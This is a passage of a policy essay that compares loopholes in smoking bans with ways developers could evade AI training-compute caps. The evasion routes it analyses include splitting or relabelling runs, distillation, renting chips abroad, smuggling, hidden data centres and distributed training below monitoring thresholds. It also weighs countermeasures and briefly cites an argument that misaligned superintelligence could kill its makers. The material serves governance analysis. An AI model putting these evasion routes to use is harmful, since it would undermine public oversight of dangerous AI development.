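### Roofed terraces and bar-room theatre

Even a ban without exemptions needs a definition of where it applies. In England a roofed space counts as enclosed if the openings in its walls make up less than half of the wall area, and doors and windows that can shut do not count as openings. If a roofed terrace measures 10 metres by 5 and has four walls of equal height, removing one long wall opens a third of the wall area and smoking is still illegal, but removing a short wall as well opens exactly half and makes smoking legal.

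An inspector can check with a tape measure whether the openings reach 50%, but smoke does not suddenly disperse at that point. Tong, Goodman and Vardoulakis (2024), in *Impact of secondhand smoke on air quality*, reviewed 13 studies of partly enclosed smoking areas. Average or median PM2.5 levels ranged from 10.9 to 91.0 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 4.0 to 20.4 at outdoor sites without smokers. The 91.0 figure came from a study of seven pubs and bars in Wellington, New Zealand, where the indoor areas next to the smokers averaged 71. The World Health Organization's guideline is a daily average of 15, though these readings lasted only 15 to 30 minutes.

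Levels are sometimes lower. *Evaluation of Secondhand Smoke Using PM2.5 and Observations* reports a median of 31 on covered or partly covered patios in Turkey, not much above the 25 measured outdoors and far below the 95 measured indoors. But the Wellington readings show that a pub can obey the law while its indoor customers breathe a lot of smoke. The treaty's guidelines recommend a much stricter definition, which counts a space as enclosed if it has a roof or a single wall. That would make the law harder to avoid, but it would also ban smoking in some places where the air is fairly clean.

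Minnesota's 2007 smoking ban exempted actors who smoked as part of a theatrical performance. In early 2008, dozens of bars used this exemption to get around the ban by announcing that they were putting on plays and declaring their customers to be the cast. The state health department said these were not real performances and threatened the owners with fines.

The bar owners allowed smoking openly but disputed what to call it, so officials had to judge it by what people were actually doing. Anybody in the bar could see that there was no play. Checking what a data centre is doing would be much harder, because the developer writes the description of each job and an inspector may see only how much power the chips use.

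### What counts towards a training run

Lawmakers have to decide which computation counts toward a training threshold, even though a threshold looks more precise than a word such as "enclosed". At first, most people counted only pretraining, which used nearly all the compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because two other uses of compute have become more important: reinforcement learning and the extra computing a finished model can do to give a better answer. A threshold that counted only pretraining, unlike California's, would miss a growing part of the total.

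Generated data and copying are harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher uses 370 billion parameters for each token, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and now writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 37 billion parameters. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. The total depends on where the law starts counting:

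| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Also generating its data | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Also training the teacher | 3.4 × 10^25 |

Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, the student is legal under the first two ways of counting and about 34 times over the limit under the third. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer that trains a teacher above a threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. A cap would make training the teacher illegal, so this method works best against rules that apply when a model is released. Under a cap, the danger is a teacher that predates the law, comes from another country or is free to download.

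Counting the teacher model's training compute every time would close that gap but also catch a lot of harmless work. A university that used a large commercial model to write practice questions for a tiny one could exceed the limit without knowing it, especially because AI companies seldom publish how much compute they used.

A limit on each run also needs a rule for adding runs together. Otherwise, under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, save the parameters, and start another run from them. Ten such runs would use nine times the cap without any of them exceeding it. Ansari reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. This is also the size below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

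The obvious remedy is to count all the computation used to produce a model's current parameters, however many runs it took. The EU AI Act uses such a cumulative total, and the MIRI draft has its separate cap on further training of older models. But this remedy requires knowing when two models count as the same one, and developers can merge models, add layers to an old one or reuse parts of several. Ansari cites an analysis by Jones that finds the notion of a "distinct model" unclear in such cases. A regulator could instead cap each developer's total training compute each year, but this would also restrict a company that trained many small models, none of them dangerous.

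### "Only serving users"

The simplest way to avoid a limit on training may be to describe training as something else. Serving users and training a model used to be clearly different. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers can take much of the compute, and it is the same computation as answering customers.

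A developer could record most of a reinforcement learning run as serving users and only the updates to the model's weights as training. It could also serve customers and decide months later to train on their conversations. In that case, nobody could have classified the work correctly at the time. A law could count generating text as training if the text is later used for training, but an inspector would then have to trace the data from one job to the next. Ansari warns that training and use may become harder to tell apart as the two converge technically.

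Some developers may not need the extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could reason at length or try many times. Ansari finds that the European, American and British rules he surveys do not regulate the computing a model uses to answer, and concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but not enough on their own.

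He also rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. Commercial versions of the technology behind 15 of them already exist, but none would be adequate against a state determined to evade it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so a limit on use would also require supervising far smaller clusters.

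### How a fixed threshold weakens

Even a threshold that nobody avoids loses force over time as training methods improve. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If it falls by a factor r each year, a capability that now takes C FLOP will fit under a threshold T after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(r) years

For a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP, this gives:

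| Yearly improvement | Fits under 10^24 (MIRI cap) | Fits under 10^22 (no approval needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Once the training takes less than 10^22 FLOP, the largest cluster that can legally go unregistered could complete it in about a week. Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary too widely for a reliable timetable, and progress under a cap might be slower than in the past because developers could no longer test new methods in very large runs. But even at the lowest estimated rate, progress would undermine a permanent cap within a decade.

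The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP already shows some of this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as leading American models on many tests at release, but its pretraining used far less compute than that. Ansari's earlier review cites one author who calls the threshold "structurally obsolete".

Others have recommended raising the same threshold to 10^26. Both views can make sense because they serve different aims. The compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, so a reporting duty meant for only the leading models needs a rising threshold, or it will soon cover dozens of companies. A cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach needs a falling threshold, so lawmakers who used a reporting law's figure as a cap would end up raising it when they needed to lower it.

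Lowering a threshold also makes it harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, expects the search for hidden computing capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail, because small facilities are hard to detect. As hardware improves, the same amount of compute fits into a smaller building every year. A low threshold also affects more people. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and business work.

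### Adjustable thresholds and bright lines

Most proposed remedies let someone change the threshold. The European Commission can already update its threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so. Some researchers want regular reviews, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that any threshold in law be open to change. But reviews are slow. If methods improve tenfold in a year, a threshold that was right in January is ten times too high by December. Lawmakers could require an automatic yearly reduction, but they would have to choose a rate when estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of 20.

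Barnett argues that governments would also need restrictions on research, like those in the MIRI draft, to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the field and interviewing them about their work. This addresses the cause of the erosion, but it is far more intrusive than a cap on data centres and would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

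Another remedy is to drop the numerical threshold and forbid the dangerous AI directly, as the permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. The legal objection is that a rule has to apply before the harm occurs. If a law forbids AI that could cause human extinction, a prosecutor cannot prove the offence beforehand, and no one would be alive to prosecute it afterwards. Vague wording also lets a company's lawyers argue that each new model falls just outside the ban.

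Arms control offers a model for setting clear limits well before harm occurs. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough to make a bomb, and the strictest missile export controls start at the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Officials can measure both without predicting a war, and a FLOP threshold has the same advantage. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends mainly on physics, the compute needed for a dangerous model changes with new research.

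A precise rule can also draw the line in the wrong place. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, defined many of them partly by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and kept selling similar rifles. Many countries' tax laws partly address this problem by combining exact rates and limits with a general rule that lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax.

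A training-run limit could likewise set a fixed number of FLOP, let a regulator lower it quickly, and prohibit splitting or relabelling runs to stay below it. Honest developers would be less certain about what was legal and could reasonably ask for rulings in advance. The regulator would still need the developer's records to see that ten small runs were really one large one.

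## Moving or hiding the restricted activity

A smoker who takes a cigarette out to the pavement has moved it to a place the law does not cover, which is displacement. Smoking in a pub after the landlord has drawn the curtains is concealment, and it is still illegal. More inspections help against concealment but not displacement, because smoking on the pavement is not a violation.

Smoke-free laws could succeed even if smokers moved outside, because the laws were meant to protect people indoors, and a cigarette on the pavement does those people little harm. Hidden smoking indoors was a much bigger problem, because bar staff breathe the smoke whether or not an inspector hears about it. But the smell makes smoking hard to hide for long.

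A limit on training runs could not tolerate developers moving or hiding their runs if its purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. A model trained abroad is as capable as one trained at home, and its developer could send the parameters back over the internet within hours.

### Drivers, casinos and garages

Displacement did some harm even under smoke-free laws. *Drunk driving after the passage of smoking bans in bars* (Adams and Cotti, 2008) compared American jurisdictions that had banned smoking in bars with those that had not. Fatal accidents involving alcohol increased after the bans, but not in the jurisdictions without them.

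Some smokers may have driven to a neighbouring jurisdiction where they could still smoke in a bar. Others may have driven farther within their own area, to a bar with outdoor seating or one that ignored the ban. The evidence was consistent with both explanations. Some smokers presumably stayed at home instead, but the extra miles that others drove more than cancelled out the benefit of this.

The researchers had expected accidents to fall, and Adams told The Gazette that their first thought was to throw the result away. The result held up under a long series of checks, but places that pass bans may differ from other places in ways that no check can fully account for.

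A wider ban removes borders that people could cross to avoid it, but they can still travel to whatever it exempts. The study suggested that a statewide ban might reduce the effect, according to MPR News' *Local smoking bans shown to increase drunk driving* (2008), and Adams told the Gazette that a well-enforced national ban would leave people no reason to travel. But the newspaper also expected Iowa's smokers to start driving to casinos, which a compromise in the state's bill exempted.

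New Zealand's ban was national, so smokers could not avoid it by driving to another town, but some people reportedly ran unlicensed bars in their garages. People could legally smoke in a private garage but could not sell alcohol there without a licence, so these bars moved the smoking and hid the alcohol sales. The reports are anecdotal, and sales in licensed bars held steady after the ban, so the garage bars probably took little of their business.

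### Cigarette smuggling

Concealment is a much bigger problem for tobacco taxes than for smoke-free laws. A smoke-free law regulates what people do in a room, regardless of where their cigarettes came from. A tax applies to the cigarettes themselves, which are small, keep for months, and sell for far more in some countries than in others. A shipping container holds about 10 million cigarettes, which would sell for $2.5 million at $5 for a pack of 20.

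The World Health Organization usually estimates that about one in ten cigarettes worldwide is illicit, but the share varies widely between countries. In Australia, where taxes are very high, officials estimated in 2025 that illegal products made up at least half of the tobacco market. All such figures are uncertain, partly because tobacco companies pay for some of the research and use high estimates to argue against tax rises.

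Governments have responded by trying to control the supply chain. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a supplement to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, entered into force in 2018. It requires member states to license manufacturers, make companies check their customers, and put a unique mark on every pack so that officials can find out where a smuggled pack left the legal trade. Governments may not hand these duties to the tobacco industry, some of whose members had supplied smugglers.

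The protocol's achievements so far are mostly administrative. It has about 70 members, and the European Union has traced cigarette packs since 2019. But the United States has not joined, and the usual estimate is still that about one in ten cigarettes worldwide is illicit. Tracing has clearly not ended smuggling, though smuggling might have been worse without the protocol.

AI chips are more like smuggled cigarettes than smoke in a bar. They are even more portable for their value, since $2.5 million would buy about 80 H100s at 2025 prices, which would fit in ten servers. However, investigators have much longer to find a chip than to catch a smoker, who destroys the evidence within minutes. A chip has to run for weeks or years to be useful, and it needs electricity, cooling and maintenance all that time.

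### Moving to another country

A developer could escape a national limit by openly training its models in a country without one. This is displacement, like smokers driving to a bar in the next county to avoid a local ban.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research summaries, reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A limit that both countries adopted would therefore cover about four-fifths of the total. The remaining 18% would still be about 4 million H100-equivalents, based on the world stock of roughly 22 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the end of 2025. One-twentieth of those 4 million, running at half speed, would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law in under two weeks.

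Relocation would be slow and expensive for a developer that had to build its own cluster. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, excluding the building, and a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build and connect to the grid. The developer would also have to persuade its researchers to move, or let them stay and work remotely from a country where helping with the run might be a crime.

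All of this would leave plenty of evidence, including building permits, power contracts, chip orders and job advertisements. The home government would probably know about the move long before training began, but to act it would need a law that still applied after the move.

American export rules show how a law can still apply when a company buys through a foreign subsidiary. According to May guidance from BIS (2026), the licence requirement for advanced chips covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by using a subsidiary elsewhere. Whether companies had done so anyway is in dispute. Quartz (2026) reports that a loophole opened after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to chips. BIS says the requirement had been in place since 2023.

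A training-run limit could likewise apply to a company and its subsidiaries wherever they trained. A US limit of this kind would have wide reach at present, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute. But it would not cover a new foreign company that hired the same researchers, so in the long run other countries would need to adopt the limit too.

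### Renting chips abroad

Renting is much quicker than moving because the chips are already running. Until recently, it was also a legal way for Chinese companies to use chips they could not buy. Tan (2026) gives several examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

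Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. They could still be enough to break a limit on training, depending on where it is set. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so INF Tech's 2,300 running at half speed would exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. At the same rate, Tencent's 15,000 would exceed 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks.

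The export rule of November 2026 now restricts these arrangements. Morrison Foerster explain that a licence is required when a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule combines the totals of data centres that operate as a linked whole. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which puts existing contracts in doubt. Tan says customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

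The threshold fits the rule's purpose of denying China large amounts of computing power, but it would be too high for a strict cap. At half speed, 760 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Renting computing power leaves contracts, invoices and usage records, but they belong to the provider, and a foreign provider may not want to share them. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several, so no single provider sees the whole run. Tan adds that the US government can collect intelligence on foreign customers from American cloud companies, so driving those customers away could leave the government knowing less about Chinese AI.

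### Buying smuggled chips

Smuggling is a form of concealment, and it has already happened on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

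Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first began with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. The detection rate it used is largely a guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

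The second method started from the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled, then allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two results are reassuringly close, but the ranges are wide, and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, the Justice Department is prosecuting employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of these servers reached China, but not that the rest did. The other is Megaspeed, which is still under investigation.

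Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for that year. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

A developer with 1% of the 660,000 could pass 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days and 10^26 in about a year. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but that would hardly deter a company that expected a billion-dollar gain from an illegal run. The delay from buying smuggled chips is harder to estimate, because small orders may be quick while a large one needs many sellers or a big shipment that somebody may notice.

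Large orders attract attention. A $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, though Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Trade statistics can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap Epoch AI calls consistent with smuggling. Such a gap could help investigators decide which trade route to examine, but it doesn't identify the companies involved.

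### The officials looking for smuggled chips

American officials have brought some large smuggling cases. On 1 October 2026, they arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments' *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. It also says fines across all export-control cases have increased eighteenfold since the Biden administration.

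BIS, the agency responsible for enforcing the rules, is small for the job. In 2023, it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Ireland, a country of about four million people, used the equivalent of 40 to 50 full-time inspectors for smoking checks in the first year of its ban. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS's checks on physical exports alone already strain its resources. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes bipartisan opposition to proposed cuts to the agency's budget.

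Besides staffing, political pressure may be a weakness. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that, according to insiders, senior officials impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling and Commerce Department investigators turned to the FBI for help. These are allegations, and the joint statement describes the department's record as extremely strong. But a training-run limit would affect even more valuable companies, so whoever enforced it would probably need some protection from political pressure.

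### Running an undeclared data centre

A developer that had obtained chips could put them in a building that it did not declare. How easily it could hide the building depends on the size of the run and how long it was prepared to wait. If each H100 runs at half speed and draws about 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, a run would need roughly:

| Size of run | Finished in 30 days | Finished in a year |
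|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 780 chips, 1 megawatt | 64 chips, 0.08 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 78,000 chips, 100 megawatts | 6,400 chips, 8 megawatts |

A 100-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a small city and would be very hard to hide. Outside researchers can assess such sites. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Neither site was secret, but an investigator could look for the same kinds of evidence when searching for an undeclared one.

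A smaller run is harder to detect by its power use. Ansari reports that training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 120 American homes. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP (RAND's figure is higher), nearly two-fifths of what the MIRI draft would allow. Many ordinary factories use far more power, and inspectors could use a meter on the supply to detect the training only if they already had a reason to install one.

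The slowest of these runs would need about $2 million of chips at 2025 prices, and a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would need about $200 million. Training more slowly saves money and reduces the heat and power use that satellites or grid operators might notice. But it also gives employees, suppliers and inspectors more time to expose the run, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

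### Distributed training

A developer could also divide the chips among many small sites. Until recently this was impractical for large models because the links between sites were too slow. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, and software averages them. An ordinary internet connection can be fast enough for this exchange.

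*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how far a rich developer could get this way. Rahman works at MIRI and tested the institute's draft treaty, which requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the simulation, every site stays below that limit and has a consumer-grade connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The developer has two years, and the authorities are actively searching for illegal training.

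The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth doing. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better equipment and still finish first. The maximum in years is

T = 1 / (h + s + i)

where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending (expressed as natural logarithms). At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years. A successful limit would therefore also make slow, secret training more worthwhile.

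Distributed training wastes some of the computation. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which reduces the useful work by 2–10% in the runs that Rahman modelled, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most and can leave as little as 15% of the work useful. Limited memory at each site adds to the loss, because the developer may have to train a model that is too small for so much computation, or divide a larger one between sites, which is inefficient in other ways.

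The table below shows the cheapest arrangements in the simulation for the thresholds in three sets of rules. The third column is calculated from Rahman's efficiency figures.

| Threshold | Cost of hardware | FLOP actually performed | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI draft) | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
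| 10^26 (SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Distributed training is cheap and fairly efficient just above the lowest threshold. At the highest threshold, the developer performs about twelve times as many operations as an ordinary cluster would need, and spends $3.8 billion on a model no better than one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Distributed training would therefore be a practical way to break a strict cap, though not a good way to build the largest models.

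Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. Developers have little reason to do this today, since they are unlikely to spend billions to avoid the paperwork that SB 53 requires, particularly when the fines are so small. The finding matters much more for a rule that bans training outright.

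The efficiency losses in the largest runs spread across many sites are very uncertain. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the MIRI draft's cap and one two-hundredth of California's threshold. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, while the larger simulations involve thousands of sites. Under more cautious assumptions about one of the losses, the useful compute of a 2,000-site run falls by almost half.

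Some evidence suggests that Rahman was too pessimistic about the technology. Covenant-72B compressed its exchanges 146-fold with little loss of quality, whereas the simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression. But Rahman also makes the optimistic assumptions that the developer has unlimited good training data and that all the sites finish each round of work on time.

The cheapest arrangements only just reach their thresholds in two years, so Rahman's argument that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins cannot be true of them. A developer who wanted to finish in six months would need at least four times as much hardware. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, that would still probably cost less than $10 million.

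### Catching a distributed run

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
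| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

None of the six measures rates better than medium against a government. Limits on internet speed would have to apply to households as well, and Rahman doubts authorities could stop a determined developer from getting a fast connection. Monitoring internet traffic would also achieve little, because the sites need to exchange less data than an ordinary household connection can carry, and encryption hides the content.

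A chip register is more promising because distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips than an ordinary run. If chips also reported their locations, it would be a warning sign if a large number stopped reporting at once. But older chips cannot report their locations, and newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so a developer could supplement registered chips with old unregistered ones.

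The proposal to register clusters by memory is new. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, says the institute has amended its draft treaty to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original draft a site could hold a much larger model than intended without exceeding the limit on computing power. Ordinary research workstations would be well below the new limit.

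MIRI says the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper puts the cost increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The figures may differ simply because they are for runs of different sizes. A more serious problem is that the cheapest arrangement for passing 10^24 FLOP already complies with the memory limit, so the amendment would not make it more expensive. MIRI's statement that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong for the cap in its own treaty.

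Relying on whistleblowers has a similar limitation. MIRI argues that a secret network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could count on all the technicians to keep quiet. That argument would be good if the run were very large, though even the 10^26 FLOP run in Rahman's paper uses fewer than 5,000 sites. A run just above 10^24 FLOP might need only a couple of sites and a handful of people.

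A reward could make each of those people more likely to come forward. Rahman wants a programme for illegal training runs modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty, or $10–30 million from a $100 million fine. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

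Investigators could also trace payments. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and a developer that bought hundreds of small clusters through different companies might leave a similar pattern. Once inspectors found one site, its records could lead them to others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because some new methods let training continue after the network loses part of its hardware.

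### Whether computing is too general to police

Sceptics also object more broadly that nobody can police computing because it is everywhere. Chips that train a language model can also simulate the climate, and ordinary office computers can do the same arithmetic more slowly. On this view, a government that restricted training would have to monitor all computers or accept that developers will find unmonitored ones.

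The arithmetic supports part of this objection. If an ordinary laptop can perform a trillion useful operations a second, it would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A million laptops would need only 12 days if they worked together perfectly, but in practice they could not, because each has too little memory for a large model and they would have to exchange too much data. So a regulator could reasonably ignore laptops and concentrate on data-centre chips, whose supply is much easier to control.

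Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, which also depend on scarce components. Ansari describes compute as detectable because large runs need visible infrastructure, excludable because governments can restrict who gets the chips, and quantifiable because FLOP can be counted. A developer cannot make its own H100s, whereas a bar owner can find cigarettes in any town. Even with strong support from the Chinese government, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

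This is a good reply for new chips, but it is less convincing for the millions that companies have already bought. The smuggling figures also show that controlling the factories does not guarantee control over their products. Cigarette makers, too, are few and well known, yet about a tenth of cigarettes are illicit.

The concentration of chipmaking may not last either. Ansari warns that governments have a shrinking window in which to use it, while the hardware needed for reliable monitoring would take years to develop and spread. Epoch AI's forecast suggests the concentration could persist for the next few years, since Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But that depends on export controls, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has already been using some smuggled memory.

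## How much violation each rule can tolerate

Enforcement never eliminates every violation of a rule. In the first year of Ireland's smoking ban, premises failed about 6% of inspections, and most people still regarded the ban as a success. Whether a limit on AI training runs could succeed with the same failure rate depends on how much damage a single violation can do.

### Harm that adds up and harm that depends on the worst case

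Harm from second-hand smoke adds up across the people who breathe it. Suppose a town has 100 equally busy and smoky bars, and 94 of them start complying with a ban. Total exposure in the town's bars falls by about 94%. The staff of the other six bars gain nothing, which is a good reason to keep inspecting, but the smoke in those bars does not undo the improvement elsewhere.

Some harms from AI would add up in the same way. If each model above a limit made fraud a little easier or put some people out of work, stopping nine out of ten such models would prevent most of the damage. But if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, one developer who broke the limit could still cause it even if nine others complied.

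The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in a paper on public goods, benefits that everybody shares whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ can combine into the amount X that everybody gets:

- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
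- best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

Clean air in a town's bars is close to the summation rule, in which each bar's compliance adds to the total. Protection from a catastrophic model follows the weakest-link rule, since it depends on the restraint of the least compliant developer. For the developers themselves, the race to build such a model looks more like the best-shot rule, which Hirshleifer expected where anyone's effort might win a single prize of overwhelming importance.

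### The chance that everybody complies

If each of n developers complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is pⁿ. With Ireland's 94%, this gives:

- 10 developers: 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54
- 20 developers: 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

The 94% compliance rate that was enough to make Irish pubs pleasant would leave nearly an even chance that at least one of ten developers broke the limit. If each developer has a 94% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all ten comply for ten years is about 0.2%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need a 99.9% chance of complying each year.

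In these figures, a violation counts as complete once a developer decides to commit it, but a large training run takes weeks or longer, so the authorities may be able to stop it before it finishes. Fast detection can therefore make up for many attempted violations. If the authorities stopped half of all illegal runs in time, the chance that none of ten developers completed one would rise from 54% to 74%. If they stopped nine in ten, it would rise to 94%.

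Even a limit with a 46% chance of failure might be far better than none. If all ten developers would otherwise have trained a dangerous model, the limit roughly halves the chance that any of them does. The main objection is that the developer who breaks the rule may be the least careful of the ten, while the limit holds back its more careful competitors.

### Whether developers decide independently

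Developers watch one another closely, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent, and there is some reason to think this would help. Hirshleifer argued that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule because each person can ruin the result for everybody, and he thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in the laboratory and strongly confirmed its predictions, including that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule.

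But players in a weakest-link game all want the smallest contribution to be as large as possible. A developer that expects to earn $1 billion from an illegal model while its rivals obey the law does not share that goal. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that building superintelligence is self-destructive, because a system with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everybody else. Developers who believed this would have the same interest in restraint as Hirshleifer's disaster victims. The experiments are weak evidence about developers who think they can build the system safely.

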